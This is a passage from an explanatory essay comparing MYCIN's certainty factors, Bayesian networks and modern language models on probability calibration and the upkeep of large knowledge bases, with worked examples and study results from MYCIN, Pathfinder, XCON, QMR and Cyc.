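The builder of a Bayesian network has to specify that two reports have a common source. If the builder instead draws separate arrows from the infection to each report, the network gives 80%, a worse overestimate than the 60% implied by MYCIN's formula. But a laboratory technician who knows that both reports came from the same sample can see in the diagram that an arrow is wrong, even without being able to judge any of the probabilities. MYCIN's rules contained no corresponding statement that the technician could correct.

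### What the networks cost

The Holmes network has six yes-or-no variables, and its builder has to supply 12 probabilities. An unrestricted probability table covering every combination of the variables would need 63, while the corresponding rules need only five certainty factors. Heckerman and Horvitz argue that the comparison with rules is misleading, because rules that represented the same dependencies would usually take at least as much work to specify.

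Experts may also find these numbers easier to provide. A rule such as "if this symptom, conclude this disease" requires them to reason from effect to cause, but physicians generally prefer to say how often a disease produces a symptom. That figure also transfers better between hospitals. Suppose the infection in the earlier example affects 1% of patients at another hospital instead of 10%. Each finding is still six times as common in patients with the infection, so a network needs only a new starting probability. The certainty factor for one finding would fall from 0.33 to 0.05, and an expert would have to revise every such rule.

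The tables can still become unmanageable. A symptom with ten possible causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Builders often assume that each cause has its own independent chance of producing the symptom, which reduces the table to about one number per cause. This assumption will be wrong if two of the causes interact.

The other main drawback of Bayesian networks is the amount of calculation they need. Pearl's method sends messages along the arrows in both directions. Each message leaves out whatever came from the variable that will receive it, so the same evidence isn't sent back and counted again. This is fast and exact when only one path connects any two variables. If there are two paths, some evidence can arrive by both and be counted twice.

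The statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a way around this in 1988. Their method gathers variables into overlapping groups and arranges the groups in a tree, so that information has only one route between any two groups. The answers are exact, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest group. A group of 20 yes-or-no variables requires a table of more than a million entries. Gregory Cooper, who had helped test MYCIN's sensitivity to its certainty factors, proved in 1990 that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. A fast method for every network would also give fast solutions to many other problems for which none is known. Builders of large, densely connected networks therefore often have to accept approximate answers.

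By the time these methods appeared, certainty factors had become the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. Shortliffe, who had helped invent certainty factors, came to favour belief networks. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that the networks overcame many of the old model's limitations and were a promising way to build practical expert systems. Heckerman and his colleagues took this approach in Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases.

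## Are the probabilities a structured system reports reliable?

The numbers in a Bayesian network always follow the rules of probability, a property called coherence that certainty factors lacked. But a doctor who reads that a patient has an 80% chance of infection also expects about 80 of every 100 such patients to be infected. Probabilities that match actual frequencies in this way are called calibrated, and a network's probabilities can be coherent without being calibrated.

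### Coherence without calibration

Suppose ten patients come to a clinic and five of them have a bacterial infection. A program gives every patient a 90% chance of having the infection and a 10% chance of not having it. These probabilities are coherent because they add up to 100%, but they are badly calibrated because only half the patients are infected.

The Brier score measures how far such forecasts are from what happened. For each patient, we subtract the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for no infection) from the stated probability and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. The program is off by 0.1 for the five infected patients and by 0.9 for the other five, which gives (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.41.

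| Forecast for the ten patients | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for everyone | No | 0.41 |
| 50% for everyone | Yes | 0.25 |
| 80% for five patients, four of them infected, and 20% for the rest, one of them infected | Yes | 0.16 |

All three forecasts are coherent. Saying 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to treat. The Brier score rewards a program for telling patients apart as well as for calibration. Another common measure, expected calibration error, groups forecasts by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the actual frequency. It is 0.4 for the forecast of 90% and 0 for the other two, so it doesn't distinguish those two.

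A Bayesian network can be wrong in the same way as the 90% forecast. For example, if its builder treats two copies of one laboratory report as independent evidence, its probabilities will be coherent but wrong.

### Rounding MYCIN's certainty factors

Nobody could check certainty factors against frequencies, but MYCIN's builders did test how much their exact values mattered. In 1979 Clancey and Gregory Cooper took ten meningitis cases and ran them with all the rules' certainty factors rounded to coarser scales. With five intervals, for instance, every positive factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the results:

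| Intervals | Cases with the same organisms and treatment | Cases with different organisms but the same treatment | Cases with different organisms and a different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Even with only 0, 0.5 and 1 to choose from, MYCIN recommended the same treatment in seven of the ten cases.

Treatment was stable, probably because one drug works against many organisms. If rounding added an organism to the list or removed one, the original drug often still worked against every organism on the list. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were also short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so small errors had little chance to build up.

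The result is much less reassuring for tasks that need one best answer. With two intervals, MYCIN's list of organisms changed in nine cases out of ten. If every organism had needed its own drug, most of those changes would have affected the treatment.

Ten cases is also a small sample. If rounding to five intervals changed the treatment of one patient in ten, a sample of ten would still show no change about 35% of the time. Clancey and Cooper compared MYCIN only with itself, so they could show that its advice did not depend on fine differences between the numbers, but not that the numbers were right.

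### Abdominal pain in Leeds and elsewhere

In 1971 Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the General Infirmary in Leeds tested a program on patients with sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes' theorem and figures from earlier patients' records to calculate the probabilities of seven conditions, including appendicitis, a perforated ulcer and pain with no apparent cause.

In the results the team published in 1972, the program's most probable diagnosis was right for 91.8% of 304 patients, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right for 79.6%. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior doctors recognised 75.

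Hasman reports in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the program became significantly less accurate when the team replaced figures from patient data with clinicians' estimates. The formula was the same and the output just as coherent, so the loss of accuracy came from the estimates. Most expert systems relied on such estimates.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a much larger trial with 16,737 patients at eight British centres. The first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis 45.6% of the time before the system arrived and 65.3% afterwards. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

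Probability accounts for only part of this improvement. Doctors who used only the system's structured form for recording symptoms improved from 45.7% to 56.7%, and those who also used the computer reached 64.8%. More than half of the gain therefore came from the paper form, which reminded doctors what to ask.

The program itself was far less accurate than in the original study. Its top diagnosis was right in 68.2% of 5,739 cases. Junior doctors now supplied the findings, and they often didn't run the program on cases they considered obvious. Including those cases raised the figure to only just over 70%.

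Hasman gives two further reasons why the program was hard to move to other hospitals. Doctors at different hospitals meant different things by the same medical terms, and hospitals received different mixes of patients. Suppose certain findings are nine times as common in appendicitis as in other conditions. In the original Leeds study, 28% of patients had appendicitis, so a patient with these findings would have a 78% chance of having it. At a hospital where only 10% of patients have appendicitis, the chance would be 50%. A program that still assumed 28% would report 78% there, and its calculations would not reveal the error.

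### What Pathfinder gained from a better network

Pathfinder, the program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, offers a more direct test of what a Bayesian network adds, because its builders made two versions. The simpler version treated all findings as independent once the disease was known, while the other used a network to represent the links between them.

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared the two versions on 53 cases. A community pathologist entered what she saw under the microscope. Bharat Nathwani, the specialist whose knowledge both versions contained, then rated their output without knowing which version had produced it.

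| | Independent findings | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Nathwani's average rating, from 0 to 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases in which the best diagnosis matched Nathwani's | 47 | 50 |
| Average loss to the patient | 340 micromorts | 16 micromorts |
| Probabilities that Nathwani had to supply | 16,620 | 13,736 |

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The loss measures how much worse off patients would be if they relied on Pathfinder's diagnosis instead of Nathwani's. Nathwani was willing to pay $20 to avoid one micromort, so the network was worth about $6,000 per case to a patient with the same preferences. The network took only about 40 hours longer to build. But all the loss came from the few cases in which the diagnoses differed, and there was about an 8% probability that a gap this large would arise by chance.

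The network required fewer estimates because Heckerman's software could derive most of its 74,854 probabilities from others. The network's questions were also easier for Nathwani to answer. He could estimate the colour of the material inside a cell more accurately if the question specified the type of cell, whereas for the simpler version he had to average over all the types in his head.

Storing the probabilities explicitly also let people correct them. Nathwani had said that certain clusters of cells never occurred in most of the diseases, but an earlier evaluation found counterexamples. He watched for the clusters in his daily work for a year and then supplied better numbers. Nobody could look up and replace a single belief like this in a neural network's weights.

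But the study measured how well Pathfinder matched Nathwani's own opinion. He read the pathologist's list of findings and wrote down how probable he thought each disease was. Heckerman and Nathwani did not use the true diagnosis because the pathologist's mistakes in reading the slides were large enough to hide any difference between the two versions. Their study is good evidence that a network can reproduce an expert's judgement, but it did not measure how often a diagnosis with a stated probability of 80% was correct.

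### How exact the numbers must be

Pathfinder was very sensitive to errors in its probabilities. Ng and Abramson (1990), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, added random errors to them and ran 60 classic cases with known diagnoses. The original network got 98.3% right. With typical errors of 0.005, accuracy fell to 90.0%, and with errors of 0.1 it fell to 61.0%.

Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, using three networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases. They added much larger errors to the networks' probabilities, and even the mildest level of error could easily turn 80% into 29% or 98%. Yet the average probability that the networks gave to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly. The team concluded that builders should worry more about including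 the right diseases, findings and links than about exact numbers.

The type of error may explain part of the difference. An error of 0.005 can turn a finding that never occurs with a disease into one that occasionally does, so the finding no longer rules the disease out. Henrion and colleagues added their errors to the log-odds, which leaves a probability of zero at zero. The number of diseases may also matter. Pathfinder had to choose among more than 60, and an error that favours any wrong disease can change that choice. The liver networks each covered only two to four diseases.

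The more reassuring study also made the test easier for its networks by generating the cases from the full network it was studying, so the links between diseases and findings were correct by construction. It judged success by the average probability given to the truth, which is a poor measure of calibration, as one of the study's own examples shows.

Suppose a disease is present in 70% of patients with certain findings. A steady program always reports 70%, while an erratic one reports 100% half the time and 40% the other half, at random. Both assign the correct answer an average probability of 0.58, but the steady program's Brier score is better, at 0.21 against 0.30. Henrion and colleagues call the erratic program well calibrated because its reported probabilities average 70%. By the usual definition it is not, since 30% of the patients for whom it reports 100% don't have the disease. Their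 measure, the average probability assigned to the correct answer, also rewards exaggeration, because a program that always reported 100% would score 0.70. The team acknowledges that this score is not "proper", meaning that a program can score better by reporting probabilities that differ from its actual estimates.

### What training does to a language model's confidence

A language model can provide probabilities in at least two ways. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, and it can write "80%" when asked how sure it is. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats these as separate measurements, and neither has to match the posterior probability from an explicit model of the evidence.

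Before developers turn it into an assistant, a language model is usually fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that later training damages this calibration because developers mostly measure accuracy. Most benchmarks give no points for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

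Training on human preferences adds to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right. After such training, the confidence a model states tends to be better calibrated than its internal probabilities but is still often too high.

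Training on problems with checkable answers can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%, and a measure of its overconfidence on competition mathematics rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model became more accurate, but its confidence became a less useful guide to which answers to trust.

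Developers can repair much of this damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.034 after supervised training that partly used the model's own correct solutions, compared with 0.135 after reinforcement learning.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prevent the damage by changing the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their method subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence from that reward. A model with a 60% chance of being right then receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Under the ordinary reward, the average would be 0.60 either way. The method substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, including on types of question not used in training.

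Leading models vary in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 of them 200 questions and used their confidence to calculate Brier scores. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a program that guesses at random and reports its true chance of being right. Models generally did better when they were larger or reasoned more, but newer models were not always better.

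A model's tone is a poor substitute for a stated probability. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training two small models to reason at length made them hesitate and correct themselves more, although their internal confidence stayed high. What a stated probability means also depends on when the model is asked for it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning is about whether the model can solve the problem, while confidence afterwards is about whether this particular answer is right.

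Unfamiliar cases remain the hardest. Damani and colleagues' results on new types of question are encouraging, but those questions still had known answers. A patient whose disease is missing from the training data poses a different problem, because the model and its developers may both fail to detect that the case is new. Scientist AI would face this problem too. Bengio and colleagues accept that a neural network's quick answers can be incoherent and can fail on inputs unlike its training data.

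### Adding an explicit layer

An explicit probability model can correct a language model's numbers. In an example from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), a language model put almost all its probability on one conclusion, while an explicit model of the same evidence put most of it on another. A correction fitted on separate cases restored much of the probability missing from the second conclusion. The correction brings the language model's probabilities closer to the explicit model's, which improves calibration only if the explicit model is right.

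*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) found that, across three small models, Bayesian fine-tuning produced decisions closer to those of a Bayesian reasoner than the alternative training did, and the order of the evidence made no difference. The study also tested a hybrid that read beliefs from inside the network and calculated the decision with an explicit formula. This worked once the beliefs had become readable, about 15 layers into the network. These tests measure agreement with Bayesian reasoning, which is closer to coherence than to calibration.

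*The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer practical benefit in a test with a small drone. Its controller combined written flight rules, such as keeping a safe distance from obstacles, with a neural network that had learned from test flights how far the drone strays from its path at different speeds. It used both to estimate the probability that each possible route would follow the rules.

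A controller with the same rules but no measurements of the drone's own errors crashed in 11 of 45 flights, all at the highest speed. The full system took a safer route at that speed and never crashed. The rules defined what counted as safe, but the error measurements prevented the crashes. Kohaut and colleagues counted crashes but did not check whether routes with a stated 95% chance of compliance complied 95% of the time.

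### Probabilities too small to check

Even a small probability of serious harm can justify taking precautions. Heckerman and Nathwani note that a patient with only a 0.1% chance of syphilis may reasonably want antibiotics, because untreated syphilis is so much worse than the treatment. A guardrail against catastrophes, such as the one in Scientist AI, would have to make many decisions based on similarly low probabilities.

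About 400 cases are enough to check a forecast of 80% to within 4 percentage points. But suppose a guardrail estimates that an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Establishing with 95% confidence that the true chance is no higher would require about three million comparable actions without a disaster. A new kind of action may have no comparable cases at all.

The usual scores barely penalize errors of this kind. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and the guardrail estimates it at 1 in a million, the error worsens its average Brier score by only 0.000001. Estimating 70% when the true chance is 80% worsens the score by 0.01, which is 10,000 times as much. A guardrail could therefore do extremely well on standard calibration tests while underestimating the danger by a factor of a thousand.

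An explicit model offers a partial solution, because it can calculate a rare probability from common ones that people can check. Suppose a pharmacist and a nurse each miss 1% of fatal overdoses. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of each person's misses come from a wrong body weight in the patient's record, which misleads them both, both will miss about 1 in 900. Each person's rate is 1% either way, so checking those rates would not reveal the problem. A nurse who saw the model could at least object that both checks use the same record.

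Scientist AI's safety theorem does not remove this difficulty, because even a perfect Predictor could assign a very low probability to a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

For common events, the evidence suggests that testing a system on the cases it will actually face matters more than its architecture. The Leeds program was explicit and coherent but became much less accurate in other hospitals, while developers have improved the calibration of neural networks without adding explicit structure. The case for hybrids is stronger for rare disasters, because nobody can test those probabilities directly and overseers therefore need to see the assumptions behind them.

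## Can a large knowledge base be kept correct?

Explicit assumptions help overseers only if somebody keeps them correct, and a large knowledge base contains thousands or even millions of them. Expert systems were brittle, meaning they could fail, often without warning, on cases their builders had not anticipated. The builders could repair each failure with a new rule, but the rules became harder to change as more were added.

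### Amniotic fluid from a male patient

In 1983 John McCarthy, a founder of AI, told MYCIN that a male patient might have an infection in his amniotic fluid, the liquid that surrounds a fetus, and MYCIN accepted this. Its builders had given it a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently nothing connecting amniotic fluid with pregnancy.

McCarthy (1983), in *What is common sense and what programs need it*, considered the error harmless in practice because a doctor would know better. A programmer could fix it fairly easily by changing some rules and adding one, but would first have to read part of the program. McCarthy wanted a program that anyone could correct by telling it that only pregnant females have amniotic fluid.

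In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) described most expert systems as brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognise their own limits. MYCIN's fixed vocabulary is an example of the first problem. Scientists came to understand the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and if a doctor typed in the name of a new bacterium, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". That reply at least showed the doctor that something was missing. A doctor who did not suspect a new organism would get no such message, because MYCIN would choose among the 120 organisms on its list.

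McCarthy's example of the second problem is more dangerous. If a doctor reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the treatment ended. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, tests and drugs, but not death. They rested on the unstated assumption that someone else was keeping the patient alive, and MYCIN didn't warn the doctor that its advice in this case depended on that assumption.

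### Rules that conflict, overlap or leave gaps

Other failures come from the way rules combine. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a program that looked for such faults in ONCOCIN, a later Stanford system that advised doctors on experimental cancer treatments. It searched for four kinds:

- Two rules conflict if they apply to the same situation and reach incompatible conclusions.
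- Two rules are redundant if they apply to the same situation and reach the same conclusion.
- One rule subsumes another if both reach the same conclusion but the second has extra conditions.
- A rule is missing if the system needs a conclusion in some situation and no rule supplies it.

In one example, someone had just added one rule and deleted another. The rules set the dose of a drug based on whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. These three facts can combine in eight ways. The checker found two conflicting rules, two redundant ones, and two combinations that no rule covered.

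The program also found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and both specialists and programmers found its tables easier to read than a list of rules. A person still had to check its warnings, because some combinations, such as a pregnant male, cannot occur. It also could not detect a false rule that was consistent with all the others. For example, if every rule for a drug gave twice the safe dose, the table would show no error.

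ONCOCIN's rules were unusually easy to check because they gave definite answers, whereas some of MYCIN's rules overlapped on purpose. The tables grow quickly as the rules use more facts.

### The bottleneck and the "czar"

The MYCIN group concluded that the hardest part of building an expert system was getting the knowledge into it. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls this the "critical bottleneck" and divides the work into choosing the concepts, writing the rules, and then refining the rules in response to the program's mistakes. Most of the group's tools helped with refining the rules. If the concepts were unsuitable, the builders were tempted to add more rules instead of starting again, so they were slow to discover the most basic faults.

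The group tried to let specialists enter rules without a knowledge engineer's help, but largely failed. It also considered a program that would read medical journals, but the program could handle only simplified text, and simplifying an article took about as much thought as writing the rules directly.

Having several specialists contribute caused another difficulty, because they might use different concepts, not just different words for the same concept. The group had no tool for resolving these differences. Its best solution was to appoint a knowledge base "czar", one person responsible for keeping the rules coherent and consistent. The system also recorded each rule's author, date and justification, but only as text for people to read.

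Unlike a program that compares rules, a czar can notice that two specialists mean different things by "severe infection". But the czar has to remember or find every rule that a change might affect, which was feasible for MYCIN's 500 or so rules. The knowledge base also depends on one person, who may leave or may share a specialist's mistaken belief.

### The blinded test of MYCIN's advice

MYCIN's builders tested its advice three times. In the first two studies, specialists knew they were judging a computer and approved of about 75% of its advice on blood infections. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why the group found this result hard to interpret. The specialists might have been stricter with a computer than with a colleague, and nobody knew what score a human expert would have received.

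Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, therefore hid the source of the advice. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's rules selected ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, an infectious disease fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the recommendations without knowing who had made them or that a computer was involved.

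| Source of the recommendation | Judged acceptable (of 80 ratings) | Accepted by most evaluators (of 10 cases) | Failed to cover a treatable cause (of 10 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

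The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, so the earlier figure of 75% had probably been better than it looked. The doctors who treated the patients also covered every treatable cause, but they did so by prescribing two or three drugs in eight cases. In six of these, one drug or none would have been enough.

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, too small to show that it was better. The result is good evidence that it performed at about the specialists' level on difficult cases within its field. But all the patients had infectious meningitis, so the study could not show how MYCIN would handle a patient with something else.

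### Why reading the rules was not enough

The MYCIN group found that specialists criticised rules more easily when they saw them applied to a particular patient. First drafts of rules were often too general, and the best way to discover this was to run cases and examine the conclusions. The group also found gaps in chains of reasoning by analysing the rules without running them, but it judged this analysis insufficient and decided that the best test of a knowledge base was empirical.

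Testing also misses errors. By 1979 the group had run several hundred cases, yet the version McCarthy used in 1983 still accepted amniotic fluid from a man. Real patients' records would never have exposed that error. Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors.

Test cases check only the rules they trigger. The MYCIN group counted how often each rule applied and examined the ones that never did. Some were correct but dealt with rare circumstances, while others had a mistake in their conditions that prevented them from ever applying. The builders could use the count to find which rules to read, but they still needed medical knowledge to tell the two kinds apart.

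### XCON and its 6,200 rules

XCON, which configured computers for Digital Equipment, is a better test of maintenance because the company depended on it for years. It had about 750 rules in September 1979. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year.

This comes to roughly 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. If 99% of the changes were correct and the tests missed the others, the program would still acquire 31 errors a year. An error is also harder to trace among 6,200 rules, because the engineer has to consider more rules that might have contributed.

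XCON nevertheless worked well. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy. If that range applied to all of them, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained mistakes. People assembling the computers would have found many of these mistakes, which gave DEC a steady supply of corrections. Few medical or legal systems get feedback this quick or clear.

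Soloway and colleagues report that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and rewrote the program in it. RIME stands for "R1's implicit made explicit", R1 being XCON's original name. The old rules mixed facts about computer parts with unstated decisions about what to do next, much as the order of conditions in MYCIN's rules contained an unstated diagnostic strategy. RIME was meant to make developers state those decisions explicitly.

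Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while the new version was still under development, so their study does not measure how much work it eventually saved. But the rewrite shows that storing knowledge as rules had not made XCON easy to maintain. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, thought that quick, exploratory programming in LISP suited a small knowledge base that did not change very often, whereas XCON's had become large and changed often.

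### INTERNIST-1 and QMR

Jack Myers, a physician, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, began developing INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s. They wanted it to cover most of internal medicine. By 1982, after roughly 15 person-years of work, it contained about 500 diseases and 3,500 findings. Each link between a disease and a finding had two main numbers, one for how strongly the finding suggested the disease and one for how often patients with the disease had the finding.

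This structure makes updates laborious. When a new laboratory test is introduced, someone has to decide how it relates to each of the 500 diseases, and a new disease requires a similar review of the findings.

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested Internist-1, a diagnostic program, on 19 difficult published cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25 of them, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases found 35. The team later turned the knowledge base into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which doctors could also use as an electronic reference book. For example, they could look up which diseases cause a finding without asking the program for a diagnosis. This gave them a better chance of noticing mistakes, because they saw individual entries and did the reasoning themselves.

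*Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with DXplain, Iliad and Meditel on 105 difficult cases. The programs included the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71% of cases. On average, only 19 to 37% of their suggestions were relevant, and they missed more than half of the diagnoses that a panel of experts had listed as reasonable. However, each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts considered relevant but had not thought of themselves.

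A doctor could therefore use these programs for ideas but could not rely on their lists being complete. The scores do not measure how many entries in the knowledge bases were wrong, since a program could also miss a diagnosis because its knowledge base did not include the disease or because it weighed the findings badly.

### Forty years of Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that brittleness came from a lack of common sense and that a much larger knowledge base would cure it. In the 1970s he had written a program that explored mathematics using rules of thumb. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers but soon stopped finding interesting ones. He concluded that a program needs broad everyday knowledge to keep learning, and he started Cyc in 1984 to supply it.

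Cyc had about a million assertions in 1994 and 24.5 million in 2017. In *Cyc*, a critical history, Liu puts the eventual total at 30 million and says the project took 2,000 person-years and $200 million. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about seven minutes and $7 per assertion. The true time was probably shorter, because some of the work went into the inference engine and other software.

Cyc's builders divided these assertions into contexts and required consistency only within each one, so "vampires exist" could be true in a context about fiction and false in one about biology. This makes contradictions easier to manage, but the system then has to select the right context for each question.

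Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough hand-written knowledge, this would work as a "knowledge pump", allowing Cyc to learn by reading text and carrying out experiments. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Liu's conclusion that this breakthrough never came, despite repeated predictions that it was close. Liu also blames the project's secrecy and isolation, and says there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence.

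People who admired the project tend to judge it by different standards. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", although he never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, describes it as "awesome in its scope, and unwieldy in its implementation" and regrets that it was proprietary. Marcus and Lenat proposed pairing Cyc with a language model, and Marcus tried to record what Lenat had learned from Cyc's failures and successes.

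Cyc had paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that was meant to let doctors search for patients in ordinary English and see the reasoning behind each match. Another version found a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. The rule has exceptions, but an investigator could read it and decide whether the lead was worth pursuing.

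Cyc therefore shows that a company can maintain millions of explicit statements for decades and sell products based on them. It provides almost no evidence about how many of the statements were correct, because outsiders could not inspect the full knowledge base and Cyc had no results on public benchmarks.

### Language models as authors

Language models can read ordinary journal articles and draft rules or probabilities from them, which MYCIN's builders could not get a program to do.

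The drafts that language models produce are often useful. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) asked models for the conditional probabilities in 80 published Bayesian networks. The answers were closer to the published values than random or uniform probabilities were, and they worked well as starting estimates when there was little data. But beating a uniform guess is a low standard for a network that a doctor might use. The researchers also gave the models each network's variables and arrows instead of asking the models to find them.

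Models can also leave out much of what they read. In *KGGen*, Mo, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models turn articles into knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things, and tested whether the graphs contained facts known to be in the articles. KGGen captured about 66% of these facts, compared with 48% for a rival method that also used a language model and 30% for an older extraction method. These scores don't measure how many false statements the graphs contained. More recent models probably omit less.

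Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, for facts about one person, then for facts about everything named in the answers, and so on. This produced a knowledge base of about 100 million statements, more than three times as many as Cyc's builders assembled in 40 years.

### The time it takes to review a million entries

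The bottleneck in building a large knowledge base used to be writing the entries and is now checking them. If a specialist needs five minutes to check an entry against its source, a million entries would take about 83,000 hours, or 46 years of full-time work. At the same rate, 100 million entries would take about 4,600 person-years, more than twice the effort that went into Cyc.

Reviewers could instead check a random sample of 1,000 entries, which would take only 83 hours. If 20 of them were wrong, the error rate would probably be between 1 and 3%, so a base of a million entries would contain between 10,000 and 30,000 errors. The sample would not show where the rest are. Longer arguments are also more likely to include an error, which could affect Cyc's. If 2% of entries are wrong, about 18% of conclusions that need ten independent entries would rest on at least one error.

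It makes sense to review the entries that the system uses most, or that could do the most harm, first. This would protect ordinary patients better than a random check, but the system would handle rare cases using entries that nobody has read. A second language model could review everything, though it may have learned the same mistakes from the same texts. A human or machine that reviews entries one at a time will also miss faults like those in Clancey's umbrella rules, which each looked reasonable but together gave a bad answer.

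Reviewers also have to repeat some of this work as the world changes. If half the entries changed every year, as XCON's rules did, a million-entry base would need about 42,000 hours of review annually, or the work of 23 full-time specialists. Recording the reasons for entries would reduce this work, because reviewers could find the entries that depend on whatever has changed.

### Building a small model for each question

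A system could avoid maintaining a large knowledge base by having a language model write a small explicit model for each question. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) explore this in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. In their design, a language model selects what seems relevant to a situation and writes a probabilistic program, which is code that describes uncertain causes and their effects. A separate procedure then calculates the probabilities. They tested the design on short stories about sports contests, with questions such as how strong an athlete was and who would win. Its answers matched people's judgements better than those of language models that answered directly.

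The approach has clear advantages for oversight, although a model that agrees with people can still be wrong. A model for one patient might contain 20 statements, all relevant to the case. A doctor could check them in 100 minutes at five minutes each, or much faster if most were familiar. The model could also include a bacterium discovered last month if the language model had access to recent research.

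The main risk is omission. Someone who reads 20 statements about antibiotics may not notice that there is no statement about replacing the fluids a cholera patient has lost. The approach also loses one of the main benefits of a permanent knowledge base, which is that corrections last. The language model may later repeat a false statement that a doctor has already fixed.

Checking statements separately for each question doesn't save review time indefinitely. After 50,000 questions with 20 statements each, people have checked as many statements as a million-entry knowledge base contains. Reusing approved statements would reduce this work, but the saved statements form a knowledge base, which someone has to keep consistent and up to date.

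### What successful maintenance required

The record mostly supports the sceptics. No project described here showed that it could keep a broad knowledge base correct, and language models reduce the work of creating one more than the work of checking it. The builders of MYCIN and XCON kept their systems accurate enough to match specialists or to run part of a business, but both systems had a limited subject, people responsible for the rules, and regular tests on real cases. XCON's mistakes were also hard for customers and engineers to overlook.

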